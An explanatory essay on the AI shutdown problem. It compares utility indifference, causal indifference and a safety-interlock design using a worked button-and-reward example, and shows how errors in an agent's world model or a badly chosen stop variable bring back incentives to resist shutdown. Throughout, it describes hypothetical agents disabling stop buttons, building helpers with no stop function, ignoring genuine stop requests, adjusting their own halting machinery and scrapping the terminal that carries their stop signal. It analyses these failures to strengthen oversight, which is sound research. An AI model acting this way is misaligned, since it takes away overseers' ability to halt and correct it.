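# How errors in an agent's world model defeat causal treatments of shutdown signals

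## Treating a stop signal as a causal intervention

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an AI agent that stops when the people entitled to stop it ask, does not try to block or provoke that request, and otherwise does its job well. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to score highly on some objective, and the score is called reward or utility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formulated the problem in *Corrigibility*, and most later work starts from their version. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for an objective that would meet five demands. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no reason to prevent a press, have no reason to cause one, build only helper programs and successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal task. They knew of no objective that meets all five.

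Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the shutdown button with a shutdown request that may arrive in any form. A stop signal here is likewise anything people use to make the agent halt, such as a button press or an operator's typed message. The overseer is the person or group entitled to send it.

Several designs try to remove an agent's reasons to resist shutdown by changing the model it uses to predict the consequences of its actions. The agent plans as if its actions could not affect the stop signal, or as if the signal had no effect on the agent. The argument that such an agent is safe is about that model, and it can fail if the model is wrong about the world.

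### Why an agent may resist

The usual argument that an agent would resist shutdown does not assume a survival instinct. According to *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, a capable agent whose goal is to make paperclips would resist shutdown simply because it expects fewer paperclips to exist afterwards.

A small example makes the comparison exact. An agent has one task. Finishing it pays 10, and if the overseer stops the agent first, it gets 0. The overseer will press the button with probability 0.4. Before it starts, the agent can disable the button at a cost of 1. Disabling does two things: presses no longer register, and the machinery that would have halted the agent no longer works. An ordinary reward maximiser compares two averages:

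- work and leave the button alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- disable the button, then work: 10 − 1 = 9

So the agent disables the button. It would do the same whenever disabling the button lost it less than 4, since a 0.4 chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 4.

How far this generalises depends on what else the agent values. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's preferences, and that some of these could count against self-preservation. Staying switched on may serve one goal without serving the whole set. The agent in the example values only task reward, and the designs below are meant for agents of that kind.

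### Seeing H and setting H

A causal model consists of variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which, and a rule that gives each variable's value, or the probabilities of its values, from its direct causes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set it off, and when it rings the security company may call. Arrows run from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. An intervention sets a variable from outside the model, which affects the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. If someone forces the alarm to ring, a call becomes more likely, but a burglary does not.

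Models of agents add decision variables and utility variables. A decision variable has no rule that sets its value, because the agent chooses that value. A utility variable holds the number the agent tries to maximize.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formulates the shutdown problem in these terms. The stop variable, H, is the part of the model that is supposed to represent the stop signal. H=0 means the overseer has asked the agent to shut down, and H=1 means there is no such request. The agent makes one decision before H and another after it. A separate variable, S, records whether the agent and any helpers it has built have actually shut down (S=0). Because S is separate from the second decision, the model can represent an agent that wants to obey but no longer can, as well as one that can be unplugged whatever it decides.

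In the running example, one arrow goes from the agent's action to H, because disabling the button keeps presses from registering. Another goes from H to S, because a registered press halts the agent. A third goes directly from the action to S, because disabling the button also breaks the halting mechanism. S affects the reward, and the action also affects it through the penalty of 1.

Observing that H equals 1 is quite different from making it equal 1. In one variant, the parts for the job are faulty with probability 0.4, and the overseer presses the button exactly when they are. An agent that sees no press can conclude that the parts are sound. If someone jams the button so that it cannot register a press, H is still 1, but it gives no information about the parts, which are still faulty with probability 0.4. If the reward is 10 for a job with sound parts and 2 for a job with faulty ones,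 the expected reward is 10 given the observation and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 given the jam.

The first quantity is a conditional expectation, E[R | H=1]. The second is the expectation under an intervention, written E[R | do(H=1)] in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Carey and Everitt define do(H=h) as replacing the rule for H with the constant h and computing everything else as before. In the diagram, this removes every arrow into H and keeps every arrow out of it.

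If the agent in the original example evaluates its options under do(H=1), working now scores 10, because the button is never pressed, and disabling the button still scores 9. The agent leaves the button alone, since disabling it would lose one point and gain nothing.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can raise its expected reward by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues give a graphical test for where such incentives can arise. In this literature, indifference means that the agent has no control incentive over the stop variable, which designers achieve by changing the agent's objective or the model it plans in.

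This does not require the agent to be mistaken about the button. The agent can keep the correct figure of 0.4 in its best model of the world and still score its options in a second model, the planning model, where H is fixed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes between using a model as a theory of a game, which is refuted by any outcome it rules out, and using it as a specification of the game, in which case the same outcome means that the player broke the rules, not that the model is wrong. The planning model is used in the second way, as part of the agent's specification.

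### Utility indifference

The oldest of the three designs changes the agent's payoff. The obvious first attempt is to give the agent a fixed reward c for having been stopped. Working then scores 6 + 0.4c while disabling the button still scores 9, so the agent keeps disabling it as long as c is below 7.5. If the agent can also press its own button, again with a penalty of 1, that option scores c − 1, which beats working once c passes about 11.7. Soares and colleagues prove in general that too low a reward gives the agent an incentive to prevent a press, and too high a reward gives it an incentive to cause one. As the penalty for tampering shrinks, the range in between narrows toward c = 10, which is what the agent would have earned if nobody had stopped it.

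No fixed payment stays right for long, though. In their example, an agent starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now expects more from continuing to run, so the old payment no longer matches. Utility indifference therefore recomputes the payment from the agent's own expectations.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) first proposed this approach. In its example, a person with a detonator is ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. If the AI values an explosion as much as a successful defection, it has no reason to go after the detonator first. The method adjusts the utility of every world in which a chosen event happens. It subtracts the average utility of worlds with the same history in which the event happens, and adds the average utility of worlds with the same history in which it does not. The two groups then have equal averages, so the agent's choices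 beforehand do not depend on how likely the event is. The designer does not need to understand what the AI's original utility function rewards.

The version that Soares and colleagues analyse has an agent that acts once before the signal and once after it. It goes as follows.

1. The designer supplies a normal reward R_N for the task and a shutdown reward R_S. In Carey and Everitt's treatment R_S is 0 if the agent and all its helpers have shut down, and −k if anything is still running, where k is a large penalty.
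2. For each possible first action a, the agent computes the normal reward it expects if no request comes, E[R_N | H=1; a], and the shutdown reward it expects if one does, E[R_S | H=0; a].
3. The first minus the second is the compensation, f(a).
4. If no request comes, the agent receives R_N. If a request comes, it receives R_S + f(a).

Adding f(a) in the second case replaces the expected shutdown reward with the expected normal reward. Both cases then have an expected value of E[R_N | H=1; a], so the probability of a press no longer affects the result. In the example, the compensation for working is 10 − 0 = 10, so working scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0 + 10) = 10. If the agent disables the button, no press registers and it scores 9, so it leaves the button alone.

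The agent also shuts down on request if shutting down is up to it. By the time the request arrives, the second action cannot change f(a), so the best option is whatever scores highest on R_S. Before the request, according to a theorem in the same paper, the agent behaves exactly like one that cares only about R_N and believes that nobody will press the button.

In these formulas, H=1 is observed rather than set by intervention. In the variant with faulty parts, utility indifference would score working at 10, which is the value for jobs the overseer saw no reason to stop, whereas an intervention would give 6.8.

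### Causal indifference

Causal indifference replaces the two conditions in utility indifference with interventions. Arbital credits this change to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. Olah's broader idea was to have an agent pursue a quantity while ignoring its actions' effects on that quantity through one particular channel. Taylor helped to formalise the idea in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. One of the games in that post contains nearly the same choice as the running example. The agent can make 10 paperclips, which leads to the shutdown button being pressed, or destroy the button and make 9. If the button's state is held fixed at "not pressed", the agent does better by making 10.

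*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) interprets the design physically, using a mechanism that acts on the button as do(H=1) and do(H=0) act on the variable. Before anyone gets near the button, a three-sided die is rolled out of the agent's sight. With a very small probability it comes up a, and an invisible mechanism holds the button up whatever anyone does. With the same small probability it comes up b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the worlds where the die came up a, which it scores by the normal objective, and those where it came up b, which it scores by the shutdown objective. Force on the button makes no difference in either kind of world, so the agent has no reason to push the button or guard it.

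Taylor's formula weights the two parts by q and 1−q. Carey and Everitt use equal weights and look for the policy, covering both the first decision and the second, that maximises

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)].

The first term measures how well the task goes if no shutdown request comes, and the second measures whether everything shuts down if one does. Neither term depends on the agent's actual chance of receiving a request, so the agent gains nothing by changing that chance.

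In the running example:

- work and leave the button alone: 10 + 0 = 10
- disable the button, then work: 9 − k

With k at 100, disabling the button scores −91, against 10 for the alternative. The −k comes from the second term. Under do(H=0), the request is stipulated to have arrived, whatever the agent did to the button beforehand, but the halting machinery is broken and the agent is still running. If disabling the button had only kept presses from registering and left the machinery intact, the second term would have been 0 and disabling would have scored 9. So k penalises the loss of the ability to halt, in addition to the 1 point wasted on disabling, which already ruled out that option under do(H=1).

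Carey and Everitt's general result has to cover policies that ignore shutdown requests only occasionally. Their proof therefore sets k above twice the best achievable task reward divided by the probability that the policy fails to shut down when asked. In the example, this puts k above 20 for an agent that never obeys and above 2,000 for one that fails one time in a hundred. They class the design as a special case of a path-specific objective, which leaves chosen causal routes out of the optimisation.

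### The safety interlock agent

An interlock stops a machine when certain conditions hold. Holtman builds one for an AI agent out of two models. The learning world is the agent's real setting, where it acts and gathers observations. The planning world is a model built from what the agent has learned, which it uses to compute the best course of action. A designer can deliberately make the planning world differ from the real setting. Holtman introduces the idea with dice. In the factual game, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the results. In the counterfactual game, the red die has a six on every face. The average score is 7 in the factual game and 9.5 in the counterfactual game, and one can calculate the counterfactual average without assuming that anyone has altered the real die.

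The real agent has an operating mode, either "go" or "stop". In "go" it takes whatever action is best in the planning world. Pressing the button permanently switches the mode to "stop", and the agent's program then outputs a null action at every step. The same switch happens if the agent reaches a limit on running time, or if the reward it expects to be able to collect exceeds a ceiling, which guards against a sudden growth in its power. The planning world has no mode variable, so when people there press the button, the agent carries on as before.

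Planning in such a world, the agent scores working at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 and disabling at 9. The intervention do(H=1) gave the same scores but removes different arrows. It removes the arrows into H, so no press ever happens in the planning model. Holtman's construction removes the arrow from H to the agent's halting, so a press still happens with probability 0.4 but doesn't stop the agent. Holtman considers do-notation poorly suited to the more complicated counterfactual worlds elsewhere in the paper, so avoids it altogether and draws a second diagram instead.

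Under utility or causal indifference, an agent that could carry on shuts down because R_S makes shutting down the best remaining option. Holtman's interlock agent instead halts because its program checks the mode before using any plan. This puts it close to what *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls "ignorance", where agents behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen. The review distinguishes this from "indifference", where the designer modifies the reward, but cites Armstrong's result that the two are equivalent in a certain sense.

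### Preparing for shutdown and building helpers

All three designs rank working and disabling the button in the same order, but they differ on actions that leave the button alone and affect only what happens after a press. Soares and colleagues describe an agent on a construction project that writes the control software for heavy machinery. With a little extra time, it could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button.

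In the running example, this becomes a third option, in which the agent hands the job to a helper program with no stop function. The helper is quick to write, which raises the payoff to 10.5, and it finishes the job even if the overseer halts the agent.

| Design | Work | Disable the button | Helper with no stop function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | 6 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 10.5 |
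| Causal indifference | 10 | 9 − k | 10.5 − k |
| Safety interlock | 10 | 9 | 10.5 |

Only the causally indifferent agent turns the helper down, for any k above 0.5.

Utility indifference cancels the penalty. A helper that keeps running after a stop request makes the expected shutdown reward −k, so the compensation rises to 10.5 + k, and an agent that receives the request gets −k + 10.5 + k = 10.5. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain on the task and however large the loss on R_S. The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of preparation. The agent stops maintaining equipment that it would use only during a shutdown if the maintenance reduces its task reward even slightly.

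The interlock agent makes the same choice for a different reason. In its planning world, pressing the stop button stops nothing, so building a stop function into the helper would take effort and gain the agent nothing. Holtman expects any helper the agent builds to lack the interlocks. The ceiling on expected reward offers some protection because it accounts for the combined power of agent and helper, and may halt the agent before the helper is finished. If the helper is already running by then, it keeps running. The designer has to prepare for the agent's own shutdown, and can do this by replacing the null action with a shutdown routine written in advance. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an earlier design that handles successors through the reward function. Under stated conditions, the agent has an incentive to protect the function that encodes its shutdown behaviour,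 so any successor it builds must have that behaviour too.

A causally indifferent agent prepares for both outcomes, because both appear in its objective. Until it learns whether a request has come, it pursues the average of the two rewards. In the post, Taylor expects such an agent to gather resources useful either way, and to put off important decisions until it sees whether the button is pressed.

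## What the safety argument assumes about the agent's model

Every score in the comparisons above comes from the agent's model, and so does the general result behind them, a criterion for control incentives readable from a causal diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves the criterion for diagrams with a single decision, which can be one action or the choice of a whole policy. The proof is about the diagram, so its implications for a real agent depend on how the diagram relates to the model the agent plans with, and on how that model relates to the world.

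### The graphical criterion

A diagram permits a control incentive over a variable X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to a utility variable.

The definition behind the criterion isolates the part of an action's effect on utility that passes through X. It compares two utilities for an agent following an optimal policy. U is the utility the agent actually gets, and U′ is the utility it would get if its action stayed the same but X took the value it would have had under some other action d. The agent has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, E[U′] differs from E[U] given what the agent observes when it decides.

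One half of the proof shows that there is no incentive without a path from the decision through X to utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, switching to d would have left X as it was, so U′ equals U. If no path leads from X to utility, X may change but U does not. The other half constructs, for any diagram with such a path, rules and probabilities under which the two expectations differ. Other rules for the same diagram may give no incentive, because a variable's rule can ignore one of its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore holds that a diagram can rule out incentives but cannot show that one exists.

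In the running example, the path goes from the action to H, from H to S, and from S to the reward. The intervention do(H=1) breaks this path before H, and Holtman's planning world breaks it after H.

The control incentive criterion covers only influence over a variable X as a means to reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) notes that every optimal policy might change X in the same way even though X has no effect on utility. An agent with no control incentive over the shutdown button can therefore still break it as a side effect of pursuing something else.

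### From the diagram to the world

The causal structure the designer draws, the one the agent plans with, and the one that actually holds can all differ. In formal models of several agents, all the agents usually share the same objective model. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) introduces influence diagrams in which agents with different subjective models act in the same reality. If the agent's model of a stop signal differs from the designer's, the agent may have an incentive that the designer's model rules out. If the agent's model differs from reality, its plans may have effects that neither the agent nor the designer predicted.

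Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality, and that the method applies only to a diagram someone already knows. As an example of how a diagram can miss an arrow, they cite a version of Super Mario in which certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. A diagram drawn from the game's rules would leave out the arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score.

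The 2021 paper partly answers this by arguing that many causal relations follow from how the designer builds the agent and its objective. This helps with some arrows in the causal diagram more than others. Holtman's designer knows that the program checks its operating mode before acting, because the designer wrote that check. But the agent has to learn how pressing the shutdown button affects the rest of a factory.

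To carry the criterion over to a stop signal in the world, one needs at least these premises:

- H stands for the real stop signal.
- A change to H leaves the rest of the model as it was.
- The model correctly predicts the results of actions the agent has never tried.
- The model is right about what else a press does, apart from halting the agent.

If H represents the button but the overseer types a message instead of pressing it, holding H fixed achieves little. If messages are as likely as presses were, the agent again scores 6 by working. An agent that can block messages for a 1-point penalty scores 9 by doing so.

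The operation do(H=h) sets H to h and leaves every other rule intact, so it assumes that H can be changed alone. This makes sense only if the model stores H separately from its causes.

In the variant with faulty parts, the overseer presses the button exactly when the parts are faulty. A learning system that has only seen the two together may store them as one variable without losing accuracy. Setting that variable to "no press" also makes the parts sound in the model, so the agent expects working to score 10, when the correct figure under do(H=1) is 6.8. The agent still leaves the button alone, but it overestimates the score from working. Suppose it could replace any faulty parts beforehand, which lowered the score by 1. The replacement would be worthwhile, because the agent would score 9 instead of 6.8. But under the merged model, the agent expects to score 10 without the replacement, so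 it skips the repair.

It can also be unclear what an intervention physically involves. Everitt and colleagues report an objection by David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, who asked what it would mean to intervene on someone's sex. For a button, Taylor's invisible mechanism gives H=1 a definite meaning because it holds the button up whatever anyone does. It is harder to say what would hold "the overseer wants the agent to stop" constant without changing anything else about the overseer.

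### Actions the agent has never tried

Ideally, the agent's training record contains no cases of the stop button being disabled. The agent must still predict what disabling it would lead to, because all the designs work by scoring that option below the alternatives.

Holtman defines how accurate an agent's learned model must be. Let T be the true rule that gives the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action, and let L be the learned version. Learning is perfect if, from some time on, L equals T with probability 1. That is possible in toy worlds but generally impossible in complex ones, so Holtman asks for "reasonable learning", which means that from some time on, L is close enough to T by a standard suited to the application, such as a minimum score on a benchmark. If the agent knows the world only through sensors, the readings that L predicts for every state and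 every action must approximately match the ones the world would produce.

This condition covers actions the agent has never taken. A weaker condition would test L only on the states, actions and next states in the agent's record. Holtman describes a giant lookup table that passes this test perfectly while ignoring the action. For each state in the record, it stores the state that came next. Suppose the agent has worked for a thousand days, each beginning and ending with an intact button. The table predicts an intact button and a finished job for every one of those days, and it is always right. It makes the same prediction for a day on which the agent disables the button. An agent planning with this table gives every action the same score, so it does not favour working over disabling the button. The designer may have drawn the correct arrow from the action to H, but the learned rule does not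 use it.

In Holtman's other example, the model includes a copy of the agent's own computer. The copy's output controls the modelled machinery, so the action under consideration has no effect. Blending this model with a correct one can bring back the incentive that Holtman's design removes. Suppose that after a press, the blended model gives the machinery a 50% chance of carrying out the plan and a 50% chance of following the copy, which has halted. Learning has then restored half of the effect of a press on halting, which the designer had deleted. Working scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 8, and disabling the button scores 9.

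So the record alone is not enough to identify a reasonable L. Holtman expects learning systems to add a preference for compact rules, which counts against a lookup table the size of the record. Holtman expects this usually to work if the record is large, especially if it includes random exploratory actions. But exploring what happens when a stop button is damaged would require damaging it, and Holtman lists unsafe exploration among the ways the agent could lose its interlocks.

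Recent experiments on learned world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions, show that the problem also occurs outside contrived lookup tables. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it can arise from ordinary data. If a policy π chose the recorded actions, the data for each state reflect an average over that policy's choices, ∫ T(s′|s,a) π(a|s) da. Where the policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state, a model can learn this average and ignore the action.

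In one of their tasks, demonstrators push a block to a target, so whenever the agent is far from the block, it is moving towards the block. The researchers then had the trained model plan routes that avoid the block. The model failed, even though only the combinations of positions and movements were unfamiliar. They found similar failures across several environments and model families. Giving models the exact state of the scene instead of images did not remove the problem, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation.

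*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) directly measures how much a model neglects the action. Each training run was tested on 579 simulated transitions in which a different action visibly changed what happened next. Replacing the action had only a weak effect on the model's prediction. Shifting the model's encoding of the state by as much as the new action should have changed the outcome had a much larger effect. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes a possible cause. In one common training method, the model must match a target taken from a recording that already contains the action's effect, so it can match the target without using the action. None of these experiments involved a stop signal, but they show models doing well on familiar data while getting the effects of actions wrong.

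More varied records would help with missing actions, but not if the recorded choices depended on something the model cannot see. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that predicting from a logged action amounts to predicting from an intervention only if the action carries no information about the world beyond the history the model has. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of steering a boat. An autopilot that steers from the same camera the model uses, with some random noise, meets the condition, but a skipper who feels the current and steers against it does not, because the steering carries information about the current. A model trained on the skipper's log can mistake the effect of the current for an effect of steering. It is possible to tell from the log that some actions are missing, but not to confirm that whoever chose the recorded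 ones had no information hidden from the model.

The same could happen with a stop button. In the variant with faulty parts, suppose technicians disconnected the button on a few days, always after checking that the parts were sound. The log then shows a reward of 10, less the 1 deducted for disabling, whenever the button is disconnected. A model that treats this correlation as causal values disabling at 9. In Holtman's planning world, where presses halt nothing, working is worth 6.8, so the agent disables the button. Disabling is actually worth only 5.8, because it has no effect on the parts. The designer has removed the incentive that came from halting, but the agent has acquired a different one from a correlation in its data.

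A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, presented in *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), gives a reason to expect capable agents to get causal relations right. It concerns an agent that faces many altered versions of an environment and is told of each alteration. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable. If regret is at most δ in every version, then for almost all causal diagrams, one can infer from the agent's choices an approximately correct causal model of whatever affects its utility. The error in that model shrinks to zero as δ does.

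It is less clear how much this helps with the stop button. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environmental variables that its utility depends on, and disabling a stop button does change such variables. A later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers actions with consequences. For agents that can pursue a large enough family of multi-step goals, it recovers the probabilities with which their actions change the environment, with an error of order 1/√n for goals that chain n sub-goals. But the agent must also be competent at goals that involve the variable in question, so if developers have carefully kept an agent away from the stop button, there is little evidence that it knows how the button works.

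### When the model is wrong about what a press does

Holtman's design deletes one consequence of a press and leaves the others for the learning system to fill in. The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues treats a similar problem for agents that can alter their own reward function. It assumes, among other things, that the reward function is "private", meaning that no arrow runs from it to the state of the world. If others can see the function, for instance, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. Everitt and colleagues remark that such assumptions are easy to miss without a careful diagram and point to real failures. For Holtman's design, the corresponding assumption would be that a press affects what the agent cares about only through halting.

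Holtman gives an example in which the agent's model predicts that pressing the stop button will set off explosives and destroy the agent's factory, even though there are no explosives.

In the running example, suppose the predicted explosion brings the task reward to 0. In the planning world of Holtman's agent, presses still happen with probability 0.4, and now they blow up the factory:

- work and leave the button alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
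- disable the button, then work: 10 − 1 = 9

These are the scores of the ordinary reward maximiser that the design was meant to replace, and the agent disables the button. The diagram now has a path from the action through H and the explosion to the reward.

A predicted harm much smaller than an explosion produces the same result. If the model predicts that a press will lower the agent's score by x, working scores 10 − 0.4x, and disabling scores higher once x exceeds 2.5. An error in the other direction can lead the agent to press the button itself. If the model predicts that a press will raise the score by x, perhaps because it brings a technician who speeds up the work, and the agent can press the button at a loss of 1, it does so once x exceeds about 1.7. An agent with a perfect model would also choose to disable if presses really did disrupt the factory as much as in the first case. Holtman's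 argument therefore requires the side effects of a press to be small as well as correctly learned.

The false belief about explosives makes no difference under do(H=1). No press occurs in that planning model, so nothing explodes, and the agent still compares 10 for working with 9 for disabling. Utility indifference also resists this error, because it scores the task only in cases where no request comes.

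The full causal indifference design is open to another kind of error because it also scores what happens under do(H=0), where it subtracts k if anything is still running. Suppose k is 100, and the model wrongly predicts a 2% chance that the halting machinery will fail unless the agent opens and adjusts it, which subtracts 1 from the score. Leaving the machinery alone scores 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8, and adjusting it scores 9, so the agent adjusts its own stop mechanism to fix a fault that doesn't exist. At k = 2,000, a false estimate just above 0.05% would lead it to do the same. Holtman's agent makes no such adjustment, since nothing in its planning world rewards being able to halt. Deleting the signal's effect on halting therefore protects against mistakes about the halting machinery, while setting the signal protects against mistakes about what a press does to the factory.

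### Restored incentives and accidents

In the explosives case, the agent's planning model ranks disabling the button above working, so the agent again has an incentive to disable it. That incentive would persist even if the agent planned more carefully. An agent can also fail without the incentive returning. In Levine's example, a drone's map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic even though nothing is wrong with its goal.

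Suppose a shorter route raises a delivery cart's payoff from 10 to 10.2 but crosses a stop button's cable, and the agent's model omits the crossing. The agent takes the shorter route and cuts the cable. None of the gain it predicted came from disabling the button, because the button stays intact in its model. The penalty k does not deter it either, because the model predicts that the machinery will still halt on request.

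Holtman proposes protecting the agent's computer with sensor zones. A safety system would watch the planning world for predicted breaches and raise an alarm or shut the agent down before they happen. A similar monitor could catch an agent that plans to disable its button, but it would not catch the cart, because the cart's plan includes no damage to the button.

Holtman's earlier *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes two detailed thought experiments. In one, sensors detect anything that enters the building housing the agent's computer, and the agent incurs a penalty if it sets them off. The learning system estimates only a 0.027% chance that a robot with pink polka dots will trigger the penalty. The robot enters and sets off the sensors, but the model fails to correct itself in time, and the plan ends in an explosion that destroys the computer.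 In the other, the agent speeds up a production line without predicting that the change will start a runaway process, and the factory blows up twenty minutes later.

Holtman thinks the polka-dot sequence very unlikely, since predicting whether radar will detect a robot is easy compared with what self-driving cars must do. Engineers could also estimate that risk in simulation and enlarge the protected area. The risk of the production-line accident is harder to estimate, because the accident doesn't belong to a defined class of mistakes that engineers could simulate.

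Apart from learning failures and unsafe exploration, an agent may interfere with its shutdown mechanism for an unrelated reason. Holtman describes an agent that is indifferent to the signal from its input terminal but not to the terminal's atoms, which it could use for spare parts or paperclips. The suggested remedy is to place the terminal far from the factory and keep a supply of parts and scrap nearby that is easier to get. This also depends on the learning system, which must represent the distance and the supply correctly for them to affect the agent's choice.

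Holtman's general reply is that many techniques lower these risks but none can provably eliminate them. Someone can always construct an unlikely but possible story in which the agent ends up unsafe. Whether to use such an agent then depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, and Holtman wants several redundant safety mechanisms in any powerful agent. In the 2020 paper, Holtman expects the risk to be hardest to estimate for agents that deal directly with people, because simulated people differ from real ones and real people learn from the agent while it learns from them.

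## Intervening on the wrong variable or on a proxy

The false belief about explosives and the unmapped cable were errors about the surroundings of the stop signal, and H still represented the right thing. H can also fail to represent the right thing, because a designer may fix a variable that covers only part of how the overseer stops the agent, or the agent may learn to treat something else as the signal.

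### From the decision to the halt

A stop button works through a chain of events. The overseer decides that the agent should stop and presses the button. A cable carries a pulse to the agent's computer, where it changes a bit in memory. The program reads the bit and halts the agent, along with any copies and helpers. The variable H could stand for the decision, the press or the bit, and the agent behaves differently depending on which one it is.

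Suppose a causally indifferent agent can take a shorter route that yields 10.2 instead of 10 but cuts the cable. Unlike the delivery cart's model, this agent's model includes the cut. If H is the bit, do(H=0) sets the bit to "stop" whatever has happened to the cable, and the program halts the agent. The route scores 10.2 + 0, so the agent knowingly cuts the cable. If H is the press, do(H=0) makes the press happen, but the pulse never arrives and the agent keeps running. The route then scores 10.2 − k, so the agent takes the longer route.

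Fixing H removes the agent's reason to interfere with earlier links if those links affect its reward only through H. The penalty k protects only the later links.

| H stands for | No gain from influencing | Protected by k | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | The overseer's decision | Button, cable, bit, halting | Presses the agent thinks nobody intended |
| The press | The decision and the press | Cable, bit, halting | The overseer's access to the button |
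| The bit | Everything up to the bit | Halting of agent and helpers | Button and cable |
| The halt | Everything up to the halt | Nothing | The whole chain |

Intervening on the halt itself gives no protection, because the agent then always stops in the model, whatever it did to prevent the halt. The penalty therefore never applies, and something outside the plan has to stop the agent, as the mode check does in Holtman's interlock agent.

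Moving H closer to the overseer protects more equipment, but it also gives the agent a reason to prevent false signals. Suppose a worn cable changes the bit to "stop" with probability 0.2. With H at the press, working scores 0.8 × 10 = 8, even though nobody presses anything. The agent can give up 1 point to either replace the cable or force the bit to stay at "go". Both options raise the task score to 9, but forcing the bit also subtracts k, so the agent replaces the cable. An agent that planned only under do(H=1), with no shutdown term, would have no reason to prefer replacing the cable to forcing the bit.

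If H is placed at the decision, the agent also has to work out whether the overseer meant a given press. In an online discussion of one of Holtman's designs, a commenter asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that it shouldn't try, and that any press should stop the agent, whatever the cause. Holtman did not trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in every possible emergency, and accepted that a rock might occasionally stop the agent and cause some inconvenience.

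The running example shows what could go wrong with an agent that does try. Suppose a rock lands on the button with probability 0.05 when nobody wants the agent to stop. An agent that halts on every press scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Now suppose it has a camera and believes that it would mistake a real press for a rock only once in a thousand times. With k at 100, ignoring the presses that look like rocks scores 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.9, so the agent ignores them. If smoke in a real emergency raises the error rate to one in five, the agent ignores one genuine request in five. Raising k above 500 would make it halt on every press, but only if its estimate of its own error rate stayed at one in a thousand or more. (A language-model agent faces a similar choice when it finds a stop request planted in text.)

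The end of the causal chain, where shutdown happens, needs the same care. Carey and Everitt define obedience as P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, where H=0 is a shutdown request and S=0 is shutdown. This condition fails if the agent refuses, its halting machinery is broken, or a helper keeps running. In their running example, a chatbot could respond to a shutdown request by opening a new chat window and continuing the conversation. They also define a weaker condition, P(S≠0, H=0) = 0, under which the agent never continues after receiving a request. An agent could meet this weaker condition by preventing every request. The condition with do(H=0) rules out such interference only in the links after H.

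S can also be the wrong variable, for example if it records only whether the agent's own program has exited. In that case, the helper with no stop function, which the penalty k ruled out earlier, leaves S at 0 after a request. The score for building it under causal indifference rises from 10.5 − k back to 10.5, so the agent builds it. Carey and Everitt point out that shutdown is hard to define for advanced systems. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. They write that the system would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user.

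### The signal and the terminal that sends it

Holtman's input terminal separates the signal from the equipment that carries it. People use the terminal to send the agent improved versions of its reward function, and it can include a stop button that sends a reward function prepared for emergencies. An ordinary planner would have an incentive to control this terminal. In Holtman's example, the planner types in a reward function that gives 10^10000 at every later step instead of making 10 paperclips.

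The safer design changes the planning world so that the terminal's current reward function also scores all future steps. In that world, typing in a new function earns no reward, so making 10 paperclips is the better choice. In the diagram, the arrows that ran from each later signal to the reward start at the present signal instead, so the agent is indifferent to what the terminal will send.

But the signal variable contains only the bits that reach the agent's computer, so the agent may still scrap the terminal for parts. Suppose the parts would raise its output from 10 to 10.3. Taking the terminal apart then scores 10.3, because losing the signal doesn't affect the score. If the terminal is so far away that the trip uses up 0.4, taking it apart scores only 9.9. Getting the same parts from a scrap heap beside the factory uses up only 0.1 and scores 10.2, so the agent goes there instead. The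 siting remedy described earlier thus protects the terminal only by making it a poor source of parts, and the agent still has no reason to keep it working. Holtman also suggests arranging the site so that the learning system can easily recognise its purpose.

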